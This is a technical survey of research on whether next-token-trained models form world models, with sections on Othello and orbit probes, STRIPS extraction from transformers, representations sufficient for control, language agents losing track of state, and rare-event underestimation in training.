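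Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to incoherent internal maps. Unfamiliar input probably contributed too, because the shortest-path model had trained on routes without wrong turns. The random-walk model handled frequent detours even though its map was incoherent by their measure, so a model with a poor compression score isn't necessarily fragile in practice.

Two later studies reused the taxi benchmark to compare training objectives. Teoh and colleagues trained models on the random walks, and their NextLat objective had the best compression score, 0.71. Zhong and colleagues found that predicting several tokens ahead also improved compression. The objective evidently affects compression, but none of those tested reached the perfect score of 1.

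The training data may matter more. Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing versions of Othello-GPT, both trained by next-token prediction. The model trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When a program replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the first model played legally to the end in 97% of games and the second in 5%. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a model that scores almost perfectly on this test, at least in a small world where the training data covers the legal moves evenly. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain much less evidence about which moves are legal.

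The same paper includes a test of general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The models are several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

### The inductive bias probe

The taxi test evaluates a model on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how a pretrained model generalises when it learns something new. A learner that has seen only a few examples has to predict the rest, and its tendency to favour some predictions over others is its inductive bias. For example, a model that has learned to represent Othello transcripts as boards should learn new facts about boards easily.

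For a world with finitely many states, their inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. Choose the world state φ(x) that each input x is supposed to lead to.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and draw 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on these 100 examples.
4. Record the copy's predictions on inputs outside the fine-tuning set.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

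There is no right answer for a state whose label the copy has never seen, so the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It measures how often two inputs receive the same prediction. With m_D(x) for the prediction on x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and 1(·) equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the two scores are

R-IB = E[1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

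E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states often get different predictions.

Suppose the researcher makes ten fine-tuned copies. Two plant logs that both end with a shut valve get the same prediction from nine of the copies, so R-IB for this pair is 0.9. A log with an open valve and one with a shut valve get the same prediction from eight, so D-IB is 0.2. The best possible D-IB here would be about 0.5, because independent predictions with two equally likely outcomes agree half the time. The published scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score means much without the other, because a model that gave every input the same prediction would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0.

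The method's advantage over ordinary probes is that it depends only on which inputs share a state, so it doesn't matter whether the experimenter labels Othello discs "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

### Results on the line and in Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested five architectures on Othello and on a piece moving along a line, the same task as the earlier five-position example. After next-token training, every model's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. For comparison, they ran the probe on the same networks with random initial weights. Each cell gives the score without pretraining, followed by the score with it:

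| Architecture | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM (an RNN with gated memory) | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
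| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the line, pretraining raised both scores for every architecture except the transformer, whose D-IB fell. The scores were better on shorter lines, and the transformer did worst throughout.

In Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB for all five models. A drop from a high starting value isn't always a loss. The untrained RNN, for example, had a D-IB of 0.990 only because its predictions varied from input to input regardless of the board, which is also why its R-IB was only 0.228. The transformer's drop is more worrying because its D-IB fell from 0.843 to 0.624 while its R-IB barely changed. Pretraining made it give different boards the same prediction more often without making it more consistent on identical boards.

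### Does the model group states by their legal next moves?

If next-token training makes a model merge states, it should mostly merge those that allow the same next tokens. To test this, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal next tokens and for pairs with different ones. On the line, the transformer scored 0.626 for pairs with the same next tokens and 0.710 for pairs with different ones. In Othello, it scored 0.458 and 0.625. All five architectures scored lower on pairs with the same next tokens in both tasks, and the gap was statistically significant in every case. This is direct evidence that the models generalise partly according to which next tokens a state allows.

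The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models to output the whole Othello board. Mamba models often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The models seemed to recover just enough of the board to determine the legal next moves. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because many discs don't affect any legal move. To measure how much, one could randomly change as many discs on each true board as the model got wrong and count how often the legal moves stay the same.

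However, the next-token partition explains only a small part of the transformer's poor Othello score. The transformer's D-IB was 0.625 for boards with different legal moves and 0.624 overall. Pairs with the same legal moves must therefore have been rare in the sample, and most of the shortfall came from pairs that the partition separates.

### Why a low score doesn't prove that information is missing

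The earlier probing results showed that linear probes can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT, a model trained in much the same way. A low D-IB does not contradict this, because the inductive bias probe measures how a model generalises from a small fine-tuning set. A model can generalise badly even when its hidden states contain all the information it needs.

Even a learner that receives the exact contents of all 64 squares would probably have a lower D-IB when boards are similar. The random labels may give 0 to one board and 1 to another that differs by a single disc. Most learning methods give similar inputs similar outputs, so after 100 examples the learner would probably predict the same label for both boards. The boards in the Othello test were also fairly similar. To stop models from passing merely by detecting that two transcripts contained the same moves, Vafa and colleagues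 used 210 ten-move openings that all led to one board, along with the shorter sequences at the start of each.

The results also depend heavily on the size of the fine-tuning set. When the pretrained transformer was fine-tuned on 500 examples instead of 10, its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853 and its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. The same pretrained weights can therefore appear to merge boards when the fine-tuning set is small and to keep them apart when it is larger.

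The paper's transfer experiments point the same way. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned each network to answer three questions about the board after every move, such as whether black or white had more discs. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on all of them:

| Question | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
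| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

So pretraining gave the transformer a much better basis for learning these facts about the board, even though its D-IB fell.

The data from Vafa and colleagues don't support their conclusion that models with better inductive bias scores transfer better. Their paper combines the two scores into one ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and transfer performance, but omits the signs. Recalculating the correlations between the ratio and transfer accuracy from the paper's tables, across all ten networks, gives almost exactly the reported sizes but with a negative sign, so networks with a higher ratio transferred worse. The untrained RNN, with a ratio of about 23, strongly influences this result.

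Researchers also disagree about how much fine-tuning changes a model. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that fine-tuning may only add a "thin wrapper" around the pretrained representations. If so, the probe mostly measures which features a model can make use of after a small adjustment. That is closer to usable information than to everything the hidden states contain. The result is still useful to anyone who plans to adapt a model with a few hundred examples.

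### Planets and Newton's law

In the best-known experiment in the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits would learn anything like Newton's theory. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force, which also applied to many other problems.

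A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each coordinate was rounded to one of 7,000 bins, so a position became a pair of tokens. On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about one-thousandth that of a baseline that repeated the last known position.

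The state here is continuous, so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then measured how far apart its predictions were for different inputs, and compared these distances with those for a predictor that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed even when the states were very similar.

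The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the transformer's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, and all five were wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three didn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour predictor the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

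Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that the transformer applied a different law to each sample. A more cautious reading is that its force predictions were poor. The program could combine sines, cosines and exponentials freely, so it would probably fit a different strange formula to each sample of poor predictions. Either way, the result is strong evidence that the transformer didn't generalise according to Newton's law. It is weaker evidence about what later models could learn. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking only whether models had generalised this way so far, not whether they ever could.

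### A reply to the orbit experiment

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the experiment turned positions into tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins started with its own random embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as those of distant ones. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear map from embeddings to coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model must represent space accurately to work out a force that depends on distance.

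They tested this explanation on a simpler task, predicting points on sine waves. With D for the amount of training data and V for the number of bins, the error of the best linear map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^1.33

Halving the number of bins therefore cut the error by about 60%, and doubling the data cut it by about 55%. These results are good evidence that fine bins slow down the learning of a spatial map, but they don't fully explain the original failure. The orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had precise information about position in some form.

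Liu and colleagues then trained transformers to predict continuous coordinates instead of tokens, adding some noise to the inputs to make the predictions more stable. The transformers' representations depended on the length of the context. When the context was only the last two positions, the transformers represented something like Newton's description, and a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but a probe could recover the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, which is closer to Kepler's description. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

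In these simulations the star's pull had a fixed strength, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. That position was part of the input, so every transformer had the information needed to calculate the force. The transformers differed in whether a linear probe could read the force directly. Liu and colleagues' result therefore concerns the form in which a model keeps its information, and suggests that training for accurate prediction can favour a form that is inconvenient for answering other questions. Their setup was simpler than the original, with one planet and one time interval. They also relied on linear probes, so it remains unknown whether their short-context model would pass the inductive bias probe.

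### Planning models from action sequences

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) provides the most direct contrary evidence. STRIPS is a long-established way of describing planning problems. A state is a list of true facts, and each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. For example, before a robot can stack block A on block B, it must be holding A, and B must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B, the robot's hand is empty, and B is no longer clear.

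They trained transformers on 100,000 sequences of actions from each of several such worlds, without showing the states between the actions. At each step, the model predicted whether the action was possible given the ones before it. The data also included special actions that set the initial facts at the start of a sequence or tested facts at the end. For example, the action "test-p" is possible only if the fact p is true.

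After training, the researchers recovered a planning model from the transformer's answers. At every point in the training sequences, they asked the transformer whether each test action was possible, which gave them a full list of the facts that were true according to its answers. They compared the lists before and after each action and determined the action's effects by majority vote. A fact counted as a precondition if it was true at least 95% of the time when the action occurred. They then gave the resulting rules to an ordinary planning program.

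They did this for five domains, including stacking blocks, sliding-tile puzzles and package delivery. In the larger version of each domain, the extracted rules solved 98% of problems in a maze and 100% in the other four, with starting states and goals that hadn't appeared in training. This held even for transformers with standard attention, but those transformers did much worse on sequences longer than those in training, judging every action correctly in only 24 to 58% of them. A variant with stick-breaking attention, which favours the most recent relevant action, judged every action correctly in 96 to nearly 100% of the longer sequences. A third design had the structure of STRIPS built in, but it was harder to train and less reliable.

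These results show that prediction training can give a transformer enough knowledge of states and transitions to support planning, although the planning program, not the transformer, produces the plans. The majority vote also helps because it can remove occasional errors from the extracted rules, whereas in the taxi study a single impossible turn could add a false street to the map.

The training signal also contained more information than ordinary text. It labelled impossible actions as impossible, while a normal corpus contains mostly things that people chose to write. Every fact also had its own test action, whereas an ordinary plant log has no such token for every valve. Any two states that differed in a single fact therefore differed in which actions were possible next. This made the next-token partition as fine as the full description of the state, so a model that merged two states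 would have predicted some test action wrongly. The equivalent on the five-position line would be to add a token for each position that is legal only when the piece is there.

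## State needed for choosing actions

An agent that runs a plant can ignore most of the plant's log, but it needs the facts that determine which action is best. A representation is sufficient for control if it contains enough information to work out the best action, or the value of every possible action. A representation can be excellent for predicting the log and still lack that information.

### What a controller may merge

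Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define sufficiency by which states a representation may treat as the same. Write φ(s) for the representation of state s, and π*(s) for the best action there. The representation is π*-sufficient if

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π*(s₁) = π*(s₂)

A stricter condition uses Q*(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The representation is Q*-sufficient if

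φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a

The table gives invented values of Q* for an agent that has to decide whether to start a pump:

| Situation | Start the pump | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valve open, tank full | 10 | 0 |
| Valve open, tank half full | 5 | 0 |
| Valve shut | −100 | 0 |

A π*-sufficient representation can merge the two situations with an open valve, because starting the pump is best in both, but a Q*-sufficient one has to keep them apart. Neither can merge an open valve with a shut one. An agent that learns by trial and error may never find the best policy from a π*-sufficient representation, even though that representation could express it. With a Q*-sufficient representation, the standard Q-learning algorithm converges to the best policy, though possibly very slowly.

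Both definitions depend on the rewards, so any claim that a representation is sufficient for control must specify the goals. If the agent's only job were to correct spelling in the log, its representation could omit the valve.

### The price of forgetting a valve

In this example, one word in every 1,000 tokens of a log depends on the valve's position: the "open" or "shut" in a routine inspection entry. Both positions are equally common, and earlier entries determine the current one. A model that has kept track of the valve can give the correct word a probability of 1, at a cost of 0 bits. A model that has lost track can do no better than one half, at a cost of 1 bit. Averaged over the log, keeping track saves

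(1 − 0) / 1,000 = 0.001 bits per token

If a fact with two possible values affects one token in 1,000, knowing it saves at most 0.001 bits per token. Text with a perplexity of 10 costs about 3.32 bits per token, so losing track of the valve raises the loss by about 0.03% and the perplexity from 10 to 10.007. Remembering which operator is on duty can reduce the loss much more, even though it has no bearing on what anyone should do. Suppose the night operator writes "normal" where a colleague writes "OK". If knowing who is on duty settles one such 50/50 choice every 10 tokens, it saves 0.1 bits per token, a hundred times as much as knowing the state of the valve.

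Suppose an agent built on this model decides 50 times per shift whether to start the pump. If it has lost track of the valve and assumes it is open, all 50 decisions are wrong on a shift when the valve is shut. The training signal is even weaker if the valve is rarely shut. If the valve is open on 99% of shifts, keeping track of it saves only about 0.00008 bits per token, because "open" is nearly always a good guess. The agent then does well on 99 shifts out of 100 but gets all 50 decisions wrong on the other one.

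This shows that the incentive is weak, but a trained model may still remember the valve's position. Over a billion tokens of such logs, the saving adds up to a million bits. The computation that tracks a valve may also help to track doors, bank balances and chess pieces, in which case other texts will train it. If an entry still in the context gives the position explicitly, a transformer can attend to it. The risk of forgetting is greater when the position can be inferred only from a long series of events, like the colour of an Othello disc that has been flipped several times.

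### How many bits a planner needs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in 8 Tokens*, give a lower bound on the information a planner has to keep. Let o be the observation, z its representation, and a* the best action. They call z planning-sufficient if I(z; a*) = I(o; a*), which means that z is as informative about the best action as the observation itself. A representation can't share more information with anything than its own entropy, so

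H(z) ≥ I(z; a*) = I(o; a*) = H(a*)

The last step assumes that each observation has exactly one best action. The bound is exact, because an encoder could simply output a*.

For the pump, H(a*) is at most 1 bit. At 3.32 bits per token, the 1,000 tokens of log take about 3,320 bits to encode, so nearly all of the log is irrelevant to this decision. The bound is of limited use, because an encoder that outputs the best action has already solved the problem, and its one bit won't help with any other decision. An agent that must be ready for many goals needs more bits, and how many more depends on the goals.

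Kim and colleagues trained world models to predict the next camera view from the current one and an action, then searched for actions that lead to a goal image. Earlier systems encoded each view as 784 tokens, while theirs used 16 or 8 tokens of about 16 bits each. On one navigation dataset, using 16 tokens instead of 784 cut planning time from 179 seconds to about 6 and raised the average error of the planned paths from 1.26 to 1.33. On another dataset, the error rose more, from 1.07 to 1.36. A rival encoding with 64 tokens did worse than their 16-token encoding on both datasets, so the results depended on which information the tokens kept as well as how much.

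The encoder used a vision model with frozen weights. Letting training for image reconstruction adjust those weights raised the path error from 1.33 to 1.47. In this small but direct example, an objective that rewards detail made the representation worse for planning.

### Prediction targets that keep the relevant state

Some kinds of prediction do guarantee a representation that is sufficient for control. Rakelly and colleagues compare three objectives that researchers use to train representations for agents. With Z_t for the representation at time t and A_t for the action taken then, they are:

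- forward information, I(Z_t+1; Z_t, A_t), which rewards predicting the next state from the current state and the action
- state-only information, I(Z_t+k; Z_t), which rewards predicting a later state without knowing the action
- inverse information, I(A_t; Z_t+k | Z_t), which rewards working out the action from the states before and after it

Every representation that maximises forward information is provably Q*-sufficient for any reward that depends on the state. If the representation and the action together predict future states as well as possible, they also predict future rewards as well as possible, and Q* is the expected total of those rewards. However, the representation has to keep all predictable information, whether or not it matters to any task.

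State-only information gives no such guarantee. In the counterexample, a world has four states and the agent takes each of two actions half the time. Two of the states lead to the same pair of next states with equal probability, so merging them loses no information that this objective measures. But the reward is in one of those next states, and the agent must take a different action from each merged state to reach it. The best plan that Rakelly and colleagues could compute from the merged representation earned 0.5, compared with 1.0 from the full representation.

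Suppose a valve has a single button that reverses its position. If operators press the button at random half the time and the record leaves out the presses, the valve's current position doesn't help predict its next one. But an operator who wants the valve open has to know its current position to decide whether to press.

Inverse information fails for another reason. It favours the parts of the world that the agent's actions change, so a representation can drop things the agent doesn't control, such as the colour of a traffic light. In the counterexample for this objective, the return also fell by half. Requiring the representation to predict the current reward as well didn't help, because the merged states could have the same reward.

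Rakelly and colleagues then tested all three on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each representation on 50,000 transitions from a random player, froze it, and trained an agent on top. The representation trained with inverse information encoded the fruit's position poorly, and its agent learned more slowly and scored lower in the end. In a second version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. With state-only information, a decoder did only about as well as chance at predicting whether the gripper was open, so the agent could move to the right place but then had to guess the gripper's state. Forward information worked in both games. Distracting backgrounds made the differences larger.

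Predicting a plant log mixes these cases. When the log has "operator pressed the button" before "valve open", predicting the second phrase from the first resembles the forward objective. Prediction resembles the state-only objective when operators don't write down what they did. The proof also assumes data from a policy that reaches every state, but plant operators try to avoid dangerous ones.

### Watching an expert is different from acting

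A model that predicts a log perfectly can still be misled when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. The model learns from a log that records the expert's choice and the result, but not what the expert knew.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened, and P(θ) = 1/2. In the records, the expert's choice reveals where the prize was, so

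P(prize | a) = 1

This is a correct prediction about the expert. But when the model picks a box itself, it picks at random, because it doesn't know θ. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will be certain of finding the prize whichever box it picked. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no evidence about θ:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

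Suppose a plant's operators start the pump only after checking a gauge that the log doesn't mention. In the log, "started pump" is always followed by "flow normal", so an agent trained on this log will confidently predict normal flow after writing "started pump", even if it hasn't checked anything. Similarly, once a model has written "the valve is open", it may make later predictions as if someone had looked at the valve and reported that it was open.

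Ortega and colleagues propose that the agent update on observations as usual but not treat its own past actions as evidence. Such an agent can learn from the results of its actions, and under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's. But this correction requires knowing what caused what. If someone placed the prize in the chosen box after the choice, P(prize | do(a)) would be 1, but the records would look exactly the same, so no amount of passive prediction could distinguish the two arrangements.

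The problem disappears when the record includes everything the expert used. If the log gives the gauge reading before each decision, predicting the operator's actions and what follows is enough, at least for copying a good operator. So the problem is partly that the data is incomplete, as when a text leaves out facts.

### Predicting the results of possible actions

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) includes actions in the definition of state by describing a system's state as a set of predictions about experiments that an agent could carry out on it. Each experiment, called a test, is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

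The valve with one button needs only two tests. After either action, an observer can see whether there is flow:

| Test | Probability if the valve is open | Probability if it is shut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, then see flow | 1 | 0 |
| Press, then see flow | 0 | 1 |
| Press or wait at random, then see flow | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A purely passive forecast contains only the last row, which is the same for both valve positions. The other two rows differ between the positions, and together they determine the result of any longer test. For example, pressing twice returns the valve to its original position, so the probability of flow after the second press is the same as after waiting.

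Singh and colleagues put all such predictions into an infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix, with a row for every history and a column for every test. The matrix's rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be calculated as weighted sums, and it is often finite. For the valve, it is 2. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) uses the name "core tests" for a set of tests whose predictions determine those of all other tests, and shows that the core tests' predictions are a sufficient statistic for the system. According to *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014), a conventional model of the same system needs at least as many hidden states as the matrix's rank.

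A list of such predictions is a belief state for a world that an agent can act on. The idea has returned in recent work on agents that learn from video. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proves that a representation trained to predict its own future values, rather than raw images, can be sufficient for optimal control, but its only experiment uses a toy system with added noise.

A language model can also make predictions of this kind. Someone can add "operator pressed the button" to the log and read off the probability of "flow". The accuracy of that probability depends on the training text. It may well be accurate for actions that operators often took in all sorts of conditions. For an action that no sensible operator would have taken, the model has to extrapolate, much as the taxi models did after a random detour.

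### Do language agents keep track of their surroundings?

Completing a task is weak evidence that a language-model agent knows its environment. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, measured task completion and knowledge of the environment separately with a method called Task2Quiz. They generated 30 text-adventure worlds with rooms, containers, keys and locks, along with 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. In each world, an agent first carried out tasks designed to take it through as much of the world as possible. It then answered questions such as where an object was, which rooms connected, or whether a box was locked. If the agent had never seen the evidence for an answer, the scoring program marked the question as unanswerable for that agent.

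These are the results for agents without an added memory system:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz, all questions | Quiz, object locations | Quiz, hidden properties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 43.7% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks had the best quiz score. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy worlds and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score changed comparatively little. Task success was a poor guide to what an agent knew. Comparing models needs some caution, though, because each agent's answer key depended on where it had been. An agent that explored less had more questions marked unanswerable, and those may have been easier or harder to get right than the others.

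Three memory systems, which store selected or summarised information from the agent's history, lowered task success for every model the researchers tried them on. On the quiz, all three lowered GLM-4.6's score, but the best one raised Qwen3-32B's from 58.6% to 60.3%. The researchers suspect that summaries drop details that matter later.

They also conclude that too little exploration is the main obstacle, because agents did worst on properties they could discover only by trying something, such as opening a box. This explanation doesn't quite fit the scoring, which was meant not to penalise agents for evidence they had never seen. Some of the errors probably came from agents giving a definite answer when they should have answered "unknown".

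Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied when an agent loses track of the world. Their agent kept a written description of the current state, updated it after each step and used it to choose its next action. They used three simulated worlds (an object-moving puzzle, a network of locked rooms and a chain of software tools), so they could compare the description with the true state at every step. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on, with 100 runs per setting.

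In the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. A finer scan showed the drop at about 14. Among failed runs near the drop, the written description went seriously wrong before the first invalid action in 71 to 78% of cases, depending on the world and the model, typically two steps before. The invalid action came first in at most 3%. In the puzzle, the description's accuracy fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at that action.

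So the agents often chose actions that would have been reasonable if their descriptions of the state had been correct. If false descriptions are the usual cause of invalid actions, training agents to report the state correctly should help more than training them to choose better actions. An experimenter could test this by replacing a false description with the true one and checking whether the next action becomes valid.

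The sudden drop is less convincing evidence of a special kind of collapse, because a modest loss of reliability at each step can also make success fall sharply. A task that needs 40 correct steps in a row succeeds 67% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 1.5% of the time if each step is 90% reliable. Song and Cai also chose the puzzle for their main tests partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot. More capable models did not always last longer, since the drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o mini and about 16 for the larger GPT-4o.

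Both studies tested post-trained assistants, and neither examined hidden states. An agent whose written description of the state is wrong may still represent it correctly in its hidden states, where a probe could find it. The results show that agents lose track of the state they need for choosing actions, but not that next-token prediction is the cause.

### The case that capable agents must model the world

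Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that points the other way. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, then its choices contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
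- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let p be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Then someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate p̂ with

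|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose each press of a sticky button opens a valve with an unknown probability. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent must commit to either the valve opening more than k times or the valve opening k times or fewer. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so if its choice switches when k reaches about 70, it is acting as if the probability were about 0.7.

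The estimate improves as the goals get longer. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model, if the goals are long enough. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals about the immediate result of one action, one can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from its choices. In their experiments, the estimates improved with goal length at about the predicted rate and were accurate even for agents that clearly violated the competence assumption.

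This is a strong argument that a highly capable agent needs a world model, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction produces one. If pretraining leaves out how valves respond to buttons, the theorem implies that the resulting agent will fail at some goals involving valves, and language agents do fail at some goals. The theorem also concerns the rules by which states change. It assumes the agent always sees the full state, so the agent never has to remember whether the valve is open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and to less general agents. In both versions, an observer can reconstruct the model from many of the agent's choices, but this doesn't guarantee that a simple probe could read it from any one hidden state.

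The guarantee is also weakest for unlikely transitions, relative to their probability p. With goals of 101 steps and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the bound allows an error of about 7 percentage points when p is 50% and 1.5 points when p is 1%. The second error is larger than p itself, so an agent could meet this standard for every such goal and still act as if a failure with a 1% chance never happened.

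## Rare events in training text

A model can badly underestimate the chance of an explosion at almost no cost in training. Suppose that after a certain kind of log entry, the next word is "explosion" with a probability p of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, and a model gives it a probability q of 10⁻⁵. If the model makes no other mistake, its average excess loss per prediction is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.00023 − 0.00009 = 0.00014 nats

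A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Text with a perplexity of 10 has a loss of about 2.30 nats per token, so the error adds about 0.006%, and only at positions that follow this kind of entry. Giving a common word a probability of 0.49 when the true figure is 0.5 adds more, about 0.0002 nats.

The same error could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to inspect the plant. If an explosion costs 1,000,000 and an inspection that would prevent it costs 30, the expected cost of skipping the inspection is 100 using the true probability but 10 using the model's. The training loss would be the same if the rare word were a harmless misspelling.

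Cross-entropy doesn't reward the underestimate, though. The expression above is zero when q = p and positive for every other q, so the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. If a model underestimates them, the cause must be too little data, too little capacity or imperfect optimisation.

A corpus with 10,000 such entries contains one explosion on average, but about 37% of corpora that size contain none. A model that only counted, trained on one of those, would give explosions a probability of zero. A neural network can do better by learning from similar entries, such as those that precede fires.

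Optimisation is harder because the training signal is weak and uneven. Let z be the score that the model converts into q with a logistic function. The slope of the expected loss in z is q − p, which is −0.00009 for the explosion and −0.01 for the common word. The first slope is an average over 9,999 examples that each push q slightly down, away from p, and one that pushes it strongly up. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this gradient dilution and adds that later updates from common text often overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact.

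### Which features a small network drops

A network with limited capacity may have no room for everything that would lower its loss. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with networks that squeeze n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then try to recover them:

- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)
- loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs

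ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature xᵢ is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Its importance Iᵢ is the weight of its error in the loss.

In one experiment, a network had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave each of the two most important ones its own direction and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works because features that are seldom active rarely occur together, so they rarely interfere with each other.

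Rarity therefore helped the network keep more features, as long as all of them were equally rare. Elhage and colleagues focused on that case, so their experiments don't directly show what happens to one feature that is much rarer than the rest. We can use their model to calculate this for two equally important features, active with probabilities p₁ and p₂, when there is only a single number to store them in. If p₂ is small, dropping the second feature gives an average loss of about p₂/3. Storing the two in opposite directions causes loss only when both are active, and the average is p₁p₂/3. Storing both therefore gives a lower loss however small p₂ is, although the advantage shrinks in proportion to p₂.

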